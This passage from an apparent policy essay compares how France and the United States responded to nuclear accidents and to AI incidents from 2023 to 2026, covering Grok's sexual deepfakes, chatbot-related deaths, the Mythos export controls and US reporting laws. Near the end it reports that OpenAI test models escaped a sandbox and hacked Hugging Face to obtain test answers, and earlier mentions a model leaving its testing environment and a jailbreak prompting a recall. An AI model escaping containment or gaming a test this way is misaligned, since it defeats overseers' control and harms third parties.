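Comparing more countries is one way to separate these causes. *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) used data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 to test whether the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Lucens, Switzerland (1969) reduced the capacity of the reactors each country began building. It found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide. Three Mile Island did not, but it had a lasting effect in the United States.

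The method, which Csereklyei's 2013 working paper describes in full, predicts each year's construction from the previous year's construction and energy consumption, then tests whether construction was lower than predicted after an accident. Nobody knew how long an accident's effect should last, so Csereklyei tried every possible combination of lengths for the three accidents, running 30,504 regressions for each country, and kept the combination that fitted best. The results for France and the United States below are changes in the logarithm of new capacity, so a negative number means less construction.

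| Country | Three Mile Island | Effect lasts until | Chernobyl | Effect lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7.72 | 2009 | 0.05 (not significant) | 1995 |
| France | +1.92 | 1991 | −8.81 | 2009 |

A fall of 7.72 corresponds to a country going from starting about 2,250 megawatts a year, or two large reactors, to starting none. The French figure for Chernobyl is even larger, which, taken literally, would mean that Chernobyl hurt the French programme at least as much as Three Mile Island hurt the American one. Csereklyei doubts this and suggests that France already had almost all the reactors it could use.

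The American result deserves the same caution. The variable for Three Mile Island covers every year from 1979 to 2009, so it also picks up anything else that changed around 1979 and lasted. Csereklyei tested interest rates and found no significant effect. But real interest rates in the United States started rising in 1979, when the accident variable begins, so a regression on one country can hardly separate their effects. The data also leave out plants that utilities abandoned during construction after Three Mile Island, which are some of the most relevant cases.

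Trying so many combinations also means that some will fit well by chance. In the model, the small Swiss accident appears to reduce Chinese reactor construction until 2004, a result Csereklyei rightly calls highly questionable. The worldwide effect of Chernobyl is more believable because it holds in several versions of the model, but its size is much less certain. The working paper says there would have been 82% more new capacity without the accident, but that figure treats a change in logarithms as a percentage. The correct conversion gives about 127%, and even that is unreliable because most countries started no reactors in most years.

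In this data, countries that imported more of their energy built more reactors, and the link was statistically significant in two of the three versions Csereklyei tried. Allowing for energy dependence barely changed the estimated effects of the accidents.

Other researchers disagree about how much the accidents mattered. Matthew Fuhrmann, whose study Csereklyei reviews, found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced construction. *Failing the formative phase* (Brutschin, Cherp and Jewell, 2021) examined when 79 countries connected their first sizeable reactor between 1950 and 2018. It found that growing electricity demand, a large economy, dependence on imported energy and closeness to a major supplier explained most of the pattern, and that accidents played only a minor role. This helps to explain which countries adopted nuclear power, but France and the United States had both done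 so long before 1979, so it cannot explain why France, unlike the United States, kept building.

### Chernobyl, democracies and fossil fuels

In the preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) argue that coal, oil and gas interests used public fear after Chernobyl to turn democratic governments against nuclear power, a competitor. They began by comparing the yearly growth in working reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. They counted 15 of these countries as democracies, based on a standard index of political systems.

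Allowing for income per person, growth in the number of reactors fell by about 1.2 reactors a year in the average democracy and by about 0.3 elsewhere. Growth also had more room to slow in the democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985.

This comparison has a serious weakness for the United States, because reactors start operating many years after they are ordered. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and by 1979 the average plant was taking almost thirteen years from order to operation. The number of working American reactors would therefore have levelled off in about 1986 even without the Chernobyl accident.

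The evidence from inside the United States is more detailed. Makarin and colleagues linked donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in Congress on nuclear bills from 1979 to 2014. They compared each member with the same member in other years, so fixed differences between members, such as whether their home state has coal mines, should not affect the result. Members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power before Chernobyl, but they were less likely to afterwards, especially when the vote was close.

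Donations from fossil-fuel companies also rose after the accident, by roughly 40% relative to those of other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though this estimate is only weakly significant. Newspapers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident printed more anti-nuclear articles after it.

Makarin and colleagues show that money and votes became linked, but not that the money changed the votes. Companies may have given to members of Congress who were already turning against nuclear power. Even if the money did change votes, that would not count against the institutional account, because Congress was itself an access point, open to rival industries as well as environmental groups.

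In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament. Chernobyl came a year after the miners had lost a long strike, and the Conservative government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal. After the accident, the sponsored members each made about 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than before, relative to other members, or about one and a half more a year. Members sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and those sponsored by mining unions did not talk more about hospitals or clean water, so a general concern for public health is an unlikely explanation. However, the gap opened only in 1987, as an election approached. Parliament also rarely voted on nuclear questions, so the speeches are good evidence of what the mining unions wanted but do not show that they achieved it.

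Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl cost 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain, because countries burned more fossil fuel, which polluted the air. The world total comes from multiplying about 389 missing plants by about 816,000 years of life per plant. They warn that the estimate "should not be interpreted literally", since their pollution data start only in 2001. They also could not calculate the benefit of having fewer reactors that might melt down.

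There are two other reasons to think the total is too high. The 389 comes from a count of reactors, but the pollution estimate is per plant, and many plants have several reactors. The American figure also assumes the country would have kept adding reactors at its earlier pace, although its utilities had stopped ordering them years before Chernobyl. Replacing coal with nuclear power probably saved many lives, but these numbers are a poor guide to how many were lost because Chernobyl slowed reactor construction.

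France is one of the 15 democracies. It had 43 reactors in 1985, more than any country except the United States, and 58 by 2011, so democracy alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), reports that growth slowed more in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. France had small reserves, so it had both a stronger need for reactors and a weaker fossil-fuel lobby to oppose them. This makes the lobbying explanation hard to separate from energy dependence, because both predict that France would keep building.

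### Too few countries and too many differences

Another approach is to compare a few similar countries to find what separates them. Mattsson (2014), in *Abrupt Changes in Nuclear Power Development*, compared West Germany with Japan and France, and Spain with Ukraine and South Korea. Mattsson concluded that accidents led to lasting reversals mainly where nuclear power had become an issue between national political parties, and that an inconsistent regulatory system was a secondary cause. The most important underlying conditions were dependence on imported energy and how centralised the government was.

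This undergraduate thesis deserves less weight than the published studies, but its conclusion is plausible. It fits the German exit, which followed years of conflict between the parties. But the comparison cannot show which underlying condition mattered more, because France and Japan were both centralised and short of fuel, while West Germany was federal and had more coal of its own. Mattsson also considered at least nine possible causes in only six countries, none of which was the United States.

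The recent preprint *Institutional and Structural Determinants of Nuclear Energy Development* has a larger sample, combining data on reactors with national indicators for 38 countries that operate them. It finds that countries with more capable governments were consistently better at keeping plants running and sustaining investment. This supports the general idea that institutions matter, but France and the United States both have capable governments by world standards, so a broad measure of good government is unlikely to explain why their programmes diverged. The sample also includes only countries with nuclear power, so it cannot show whether capable governments are more likely to choose nuclear power.

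With only two countries to compare, every lasting difference between them fits the outcome equally well. Unlike the United States, France had a single state utility, few fossil fuels, standardized reactors, an elite corps of engineers and little opportunity for outsiders to influence decisions. The two countries' six responses to the three accidents are not independent tests, because the same differences were present each time and each country's response to one accident affected its response to the next.

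Comparisons with other countries and within countries can rule out the simplest explanations. Italy gave up its nuclear programme despite a shortage of fuel, while Sweden's programme continued despite the country's open politics. The well-managed American utilities that Jasper describes show that companies could build reactors cheaply under American law. None of these cases shows how much each cause contributed, and it is quite possible that several had to occur together.

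### Construction, safety rules and agencies

Almost all of these statistics are about the number of reactors, but an accident may also lead governments to change their safety rules or reorganise their regulators. The institutional account explains some of these three outcomes better than others.

Institutions were probably one important cause among several of what happened to new construction. Weak demand and high interest rates are enough to explain why American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. Institutions are more useful for explaining why half-built plants became so expensive, and why France could keep building when it too had more capacity than it needed.

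The institutional account is strongest for safety rules, particularly how each country made and contested them. The price of oil cannot explain why a county on Long Island could delay a finished reactor over its evacuation plan. Nor can it explain why, after Fukushima, American commissioners tested new requirements against the backfit rule while the French regulator negotiated a long programme of improvements with EDF. Rules could also change when the pace of construction did not. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how the accident led to more regulation and tougher enforcement, and how a Republican Congress then attacked the regulators in the 1990s, when utilities ordered no reactors. Institutions explain less well how strict the rules were. France fitted sand filters to its reactors though no court or hearing forced it to, while the United States never required them, despite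 having far more court cases and hearings.

The institutional account is weakest at explaining the structure of the agencies. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, before any of the three accidents. France reformed its agencies between 2001 and 2006, long after Chernobyl, and merged them in 2025 without a new accident to prompt it. Domestic politics explains these dates better than fixed differences between the two constitutions do. Using a country's institutions to explain its nuclear regulator also risks circular reasoning, since the regulator is one of those institutions.

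## How the two countries have reacted to AI incidents, 2023 to 2026

France set its nuclear policy nationally, but it now shares most of its powers over AI with the European Union. The United States has no AI regulator comparable to the NRC. Because neither country can simply repeat its response to a reactor accident, their reactions to AI incidents help show how much of their nuclear responses came from national politics and how much from the way each had organised its nuclear industry.

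Some of the AI products that have alarmed officials since 2023 harmed people. In other cases, a company announced that its model could do something dangerous, and officials reacted before anyone was harmed. The nuclear record has no close precedent for such announcements, so it is a weaker guide to these cases than to those in which people were harmed.

### Who can act

In Washington, the Department of Commerce has the most direct power, because it can restrict exports. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers but cannot stop a release. In 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

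The states have firmer legal powers. Their attorneys general can sue companies under consumer protection law, and people who say an AI product harmed them can sue for damages. California and New York have also passed laws on *frontier AI models*, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

In December 2025 Trump signed an order to curb state regulation of AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI later suggested a bargain in which Congress would write recent state rules into federal law, strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then stop states from making their own rules. Nuclear utilities had also argued that safety was a purely federal matter, but in 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new reactors.

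In France, the CNIL enforces data protection law, and prosecutors can investigate crimes. ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, protects state networks and helps the victims of serious attacks. INESIA, a partnership of existing public bodies that the government set up in early 2025, evaluates AI models but has no power to regulate.

The strongest powers over large AI companies are in Brussels. The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU's AI Act against makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). National authorities supervise most other AI systems, if their governments have appointed and funded them properly. Anyone can send the AI Office a complaint about the systems it supervises, and employees can report their own company confidentially, which makes it easier to reach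 a regulator than it ever was for French opponents of reactors.

### What companies have to report

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" with frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents with frontier models | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
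| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | High-risk rules postponed |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", which a voluntary code turns into 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | AI Office can enforce since 2 August 2026 |

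A deal reached in May 2026 postponed the EU's rules for AI in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. The rules for AI built into products such as lifts and toys will follow in August 2028. Until these rules apply, the reporting duty for high-risk systems will cover very little.

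California's law withholds from the public most of the information it collects. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley Austin exempts incident reports from the state's public records act. By contrast, the 1957 nuclear insurance law made the safety committee's reports public.

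Outsiders are trying to get SB 53 enforced anyway. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model. OpenAI replied that it had complied, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, so the group could not press its claim at a hearing or in court.

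Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether laws like these would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They wrote eight tests for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, borrowing from public health, finance and other fields:

1. Did AI help to cause it?
2. Does the law exclude this kind of incident, such as military use?
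3. Is it so dangerous that nobody should wait for harm, for example because someone has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or the developer has lost control of it?
4. Did earlier incidents have the same root cause, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm did it do, and how severe was that harm on a five-point scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
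7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that could happen elsewhere?

Gomez and colleagues applied the tests to ten incidents. They escalated five, sent a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. One of the three concerned OpenAI, which allegedly did not tell the authorities that its systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. Gomez and colleagues discarded it because the AI had not helped to cause the attack. This seems too narrow, because a failure to pass on a warning also preceded the accident at Three Mile Island, where nobody had effectively told the operators about the similar event at Davis-Besse.

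Their criticism of existing laws is more persuasive. SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require a report only after someone has been harmed, but a developer whose model is stolen or misused may never see the harm. SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from "a single incident", so thousands of small harms with one cause are not added together. European financial firms, by contrast, must combine related computer failures when deciding what to report.

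An incident in July 2026 fell into or close to the first of these gaps. *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model left its testing environment. Unless a loss of control injures someone, SB 53 requires a report only if the model deceived its developer in a way that points to a greater risk of catastrophe. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) said the public had too little information to form an opinion, since details were still emerging weeks later. In August, OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models during training and evaluation.

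### Grok in the winter of 2025 to 2026

Grok's images are the best case for comparing the two countries, because the same product did the same kind of harm in both within days. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available on his social network, X. In December 2025 xAI gave all users tools to generate and edit images, and many used them to undress real people in photographs. Gomez and colleagues cite a count of about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

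| Authority | First formal step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris prosecutor | 2 January: adds the images to an existing case against X | Investigating judges in charge since May |
| California's attorney general | 14 January: opens an investigation | Ordered xAI to stop on 16 January |
| European Commission | 26 January: opens a formal case | No decision |
| EU legislators | 7 May: agree to ban "nudification" tools | Ban applies since 2 December |
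| Attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon | 23 November: sue Musk's companies | Cases pending |

Paris acted first because two members of parliament, Arthur Delaporte and Éric Bothorel, wrote to the prosecutor, who already had a case open against X. The prosecutor added the images to that case the same day, according to a Hungarian news report, itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. On 3 February, French police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk did not appear for questioning in April.

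The prosecutor then handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive and three companies under formal investigation, as Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports. French patients with thyroid cancer had used the same procedure against Pierre Pellerin, but a judge did not place him under formal investigation until twenty years after Chernobyl. The prosecutor in the Grok case requested that step after four months.

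The Commission's case is about whether X assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms. Vergnolle found that X had filed three annual risk reports that did not mention Grok, one of which classed the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Similarly, reactor designers had once left core melts off their list of accidents. The Commission had not decided the case more than ten months after opening it.

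Pressure from regulators had some effect at first. X limited the image tool to paying users and then restricted it further after European regulators objected, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But in June Wired still found dozens of fake sexual images on Grok's website, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to getting round the limits were circulating publicly.

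After the scandal, EU legislators amended a bill that the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act. They added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and victims can go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The scandal therefore worked as a focusing event, although the same law postponed the high-risk rules. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began.

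American authorities acted separately. In January the Senate passed a bill to let victims sue the people who make or share such images, and Quartz described lawmakers as strengthening their enforcement powers while the EU investigated. Meanwhile, according to Vergnolle, the Trump administration was pressing European regulators to scale back enforcement against platforms.

Virginia and Oregon sued ten months later under consumer protection law. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Virginia alleges that Grok's written instructions included "assume good intent" and that limiting the tool to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". The company, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly against "bad actors". The states are using consumer law to address a safety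 problem, much as California in the 1970s justified its ban on new reactors by their cost.

### Deaths and private lawsuits

Families have also sued over deaths that followed long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI denied responsibility but soon introduced parental controls. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

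These cases fit the nuclear pattern closely. No federal agency had to act first, and the lawsuits brought changes before any court had found a company liable. American juries can also award punitive damages, as one did in *Silkwood*. French civil courts have no juries and do not award punitive damages, so a similar suit there would threaten a company much less.

But to win a lawsuit, a plaintiff has to show what caused the harm. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking when they use ChatGPT. Courts can handle cases over individual deaths, but nobody can say which of those people the chatbot made worse. The thyroid patients in France lost their case for a similar reason.

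Other suits target the models themselves. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) describes a complaint by a victim of child abuse who accuses xAI of training its AI on images of that abuse. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco (Claims Journal, 2026). They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices. Opponents of reactors could point to breaches of specific duties, such as the AEC's failure to prepare a proper environmental statement. A general law on business practices gives a judge much less specific grounds for blocking development.

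### Claude Mythos and the American summer of 2026

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was exceptionally good at hacking. It gave the model only to selected companies and agencies so that they could repair their own systems. The government took two months to settle on a policy in response to Anthropic's warning.

Trump first delayed an order on advanced models because it might weaken the American lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, compared with a reported 90 days in an earlier draft. The order stated that nothing in it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

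Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone. According to the legal publication Lawfare, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

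The reason for the recall was that Fable 5 had a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with the White House. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that other available models posed the same risk.

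On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions, so Fable 5 was back on sale the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days because of the ban. French experts had travelled to the United States to study the Three Mile Island accident, but European officials could not examine the danger from Mythos without American permission.

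On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released them widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that the system is now "voluntary" only in name.

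*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in Lawfare, develops the argument. The administration had finished its framework for the reviews in August but not published it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two articles are not independent. But the R Street Institute, a free-market group, had separately called the June action the same preclearance that the order had disclaimed.

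The effect can fairly be called "licensing", though the record covers only two companies in one summer. The AEC's licensing was in some ways easier for companies to deal with, because it had a legal standard, "reasonable assurance", and a public hearing, and a company that lost could appeal. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, points out that the June order relied on broad presidential discretion and avoided ordinary rule-making. According to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, a group led by the National Security Agency was to write the framework, and some of its benchmarks are classified.

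Americans then looked for access points to the new system. On 3 August five senators demanded an explanation of the policy within 30 days, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the group Protect Democracy filed in September to have the framework disclosed. Anthropic was already in court over a separate dispute. In February it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk.

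### The encryption weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the public faced no immediate threat. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to newer encryption standards faster. The Record (2026) reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was genuine.

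Companies and agencies in this case behaved much like EDF and the French safety experts after Three Mile Island. A small group assessed the danger privately and began to fix it, and the public had to trust its account. Such privacy may well be right for a flaw that criminals could exploit, since an open hearing would help them. But it leaves most governments, including France's, dependent on what two American companies and the US government choose to tell them.

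### Three bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
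| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Places government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for unintended harm to others, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three bills, the SAFE AI Act borrows most from nuclear regulation, since the NRC stationed more inspectors at reactors after 1979. It has one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Choosing the Commerce Department is a weakness in all three bills, because the department exists largely to promote American business. A regulator inside it would have a conflict of interest similar to the AEC's.

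### Where the nuclear pattern holds

The American states, courts and private plaintiffs have behaved much as they did over reactors, acting separately, using whichever law was available and often moving slowly. The federal government has also had familiar trouble making commitments that companies can rely on. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that technology companies had bet on Trump's early promise to leave AI alone, and that by late June some of them wanted Biden's approach back. The timing made this worse because Fable 5, like the Shoreham reactor, was already finished when the trouble began. But Shoreham's opponents kept it from opening for years, while Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks.

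In June 2026, however, the uncertainty came from a president's officials acting without the courts, hearings and state commissions that had caused it in the 1970s. The American government made its most forceful AI decision in private, within the executive and relying on a few experts, as France did when it launched its reactor program in 1974.

The size of the response also had little to do with the harm. Washington withdrew two models over a jailbreak that had injured nobody, while the federal response to Grok's images was mainly legislation. Three Mile Island had likewise done little measurable harm to public health, so a salient event with few victims can lead the government to act. But the public had watched that accident for days, whereas Mythos frightened officials mainly over national security. The Commerce Department could also act at once, under powers Congress had granted for other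 purposes.

France fits the old pattern least. Members of parliament obtained a criminal investigation within days, and police searched the company's office a month later. The country may have become more open since the 1970s, as its nuclear institutions have. A simpler explanation is that X and xAI are American, while EDF belonged to the French state and carried out its policy. The French government has also supported a domestic AI developer, Mistral. Its response to an incident with one of Mistral's models would be better evidence of whether French officials still protect a national industry than their response to Grok.

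## What the nuclear record predicts about a major AI incident

If an AI system helped to kill people or shut down an essential service in both countries, the nuclear record suggests that the American response would be scattered and the French one more centralised. It also suggests that the amount of harm would not reliably predict how much either government did. These inferences rest on two countries and three accidents, so they deserve less confidence than a forecast based on many cases.

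The closest event to a major AI incident so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how the models escaped from a test environment that had no internet access. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they had inferred that it held the answers to the test. OpenAI apparently found out about a week later, when Hugging Face publicly described the attack. The models reached only limited data.

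### Six predictions

The probabilities in the table apply if a major AI incident draws wide attention in both countries within the next few years. They are judgements, because three accidents are too few to calculate a frequency from.

| Prediction | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| In the United States, at least three of these act separately within three months: federal agencies, Congress, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs | 90% | Only one or two of them act, or they all follow a single federal plan |
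| In France, ministers, expert agencies and the European Commission decide how to restrict the system | 75% | A French court or a vote in parliament imposes the first restrictions |
| Organised opposition and party conflict from before the incident predict a country's policy changes better than the harm it suffers | 70% | The countries with the most deaths or disruption change their rules the most, whatever their earlier politics |
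| If officials give reassurance that proves false, the public trusts them less for years | 65% | Trust in those officials returns to its earlier level within two years of the disclosure |
| Leading developers create or strengthen a joint safety body within a year | 75% | They respond only as individual companies |
| The developer loses more from damages, insurance costs and withdrawal orders than from delays caused by lawsuits | 80% | Lawsuits keep a finished model off the market for six months or more |

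The prediction for the United States is the most reliable because many American institutions can act without one another's approval. After Three Mile Island, the president, the NRC and congressional committees each began an inquiry, and a county government later helped keep the Shoreham reactor from opening. The Hugging Face attack had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an article in an online newsletter, reports that on 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called in OpenAI's chief executive for a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general separately demanded that the company preserve its data.

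Trump has tried to curb state rules on AI, but few voters seem to want that. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 70% of likely voters wanted states to keep some power over AI, and 16% wanted to bar them from regulating it.

After Three Mile Island and Fukushima, French regulators and experts worked out technical changes with EDF, and outsiders could rarely force further changes. An AI incident would also involve the European Commission. The prediction for France has a lower probability than the one for the United States because in the Grok case two members of parliament obtained a criminal investigation within days. But prosecutors mainly punish companies for what they have already done. Ministers, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the Commission would probably decide whether anyone could keep using the AI system.

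The third prediction assumes that alarmed people need a group or a party to turn their alarm into a demand. The protests after Chernobyl support this only partly, because West Germany had both a stronger movement and more fallout than France. American opponents of AI have begun to organise, at least locally. The AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78* reports nationwide protests against data centres in July 2026.

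False reassurance erodes trust in officials slowly because the evidence against it often comes out later, through courts and inquiries. This happened after Chernobyl and, much faster, after Three Mile Island. But nobody tracked trust in the French radiation service itself, and most French people continued to support reactors. The prediction for AI is therefore limited to trust in officials. If they falsely reassure the public after an incident, people might stop believing what the government says about AI but keep using it.

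French ministers would start from a low level of trust, so they may struggle to reassure people even when what they say is correct. Chauvin (2026), in *Un sondage l'affirme*, reports an Ipsos survey in which French respondents found AI assistants more credible than politicians or members of the government.

Companies organise peer oversight when they think customers and officials will blame all of them for one company's failure. American utilities opened INPO nine months after Three Mile Island. According to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI governance, INPO's methods became the model for the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry formed after Chernobyl. AI developers already respond to one another's failures. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own records and found three similar incidents, according to Digital Spirits.

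An AI version of INPO would still be harder to run. Most utilities served separate territories and could safely share their mistakes, but AI developers compete for the same customers. They may also fear antitrust law, and CNAS wants the government to assure them that they can work together on safety. INPO also had the support of an insurer the utilities jointly owned. There is perhaps a one in three chance that a joint AI body would inspect its members within two years of an incident.

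### What the two publics want

The French and American publics were both uneasy about AI before any major incident. The best comparison comes from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), for which the Pew Research Center asked the same questions in 25 countries.

| Spring 2025 | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 35% | 50% |
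| Equally concerned and excited | 49% | 38% |
| Trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | 47% | 44% |
| Trust the EU to do so | 47% | 43% |
| Trust the United States to do so | 21% | 44% |

Americans were more worried than the French, but the two publics trusted their own countries about equally, so a difference in that trust is unlikely to explain different responses to an AI incident. The French had much less confidence in the United States, whose government has the most direct power over most frontier AI developers.

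American polls from 2026 show strong support for stricter rules. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. In a spring survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% thought the government had done too little. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% would let the federal government block a system that posed a risk. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% in a year.

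French answers depend more visibly on the question. In a June poll, 46% wanted strong rules even if these slowed innovation, while 43% preferred rules balanced with innovation (Xinhua, *Près de deux Français sur trois utilisent des outils d'IA (Sondage)*, 2026). A 2025 American poll did not offer that middle option, and 80% said they would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). The gap between 46% and 80% therefore does not show that Americans favor regulation more than the French do.

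Other French polls suggest considerable fear of AI. In a 2026 survey for a French AI safety group, 42% wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it, and 75% feared losing control of some systems (CeSIA, *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*). In a September poll, 62.3% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity (Loupia, 2026, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*).

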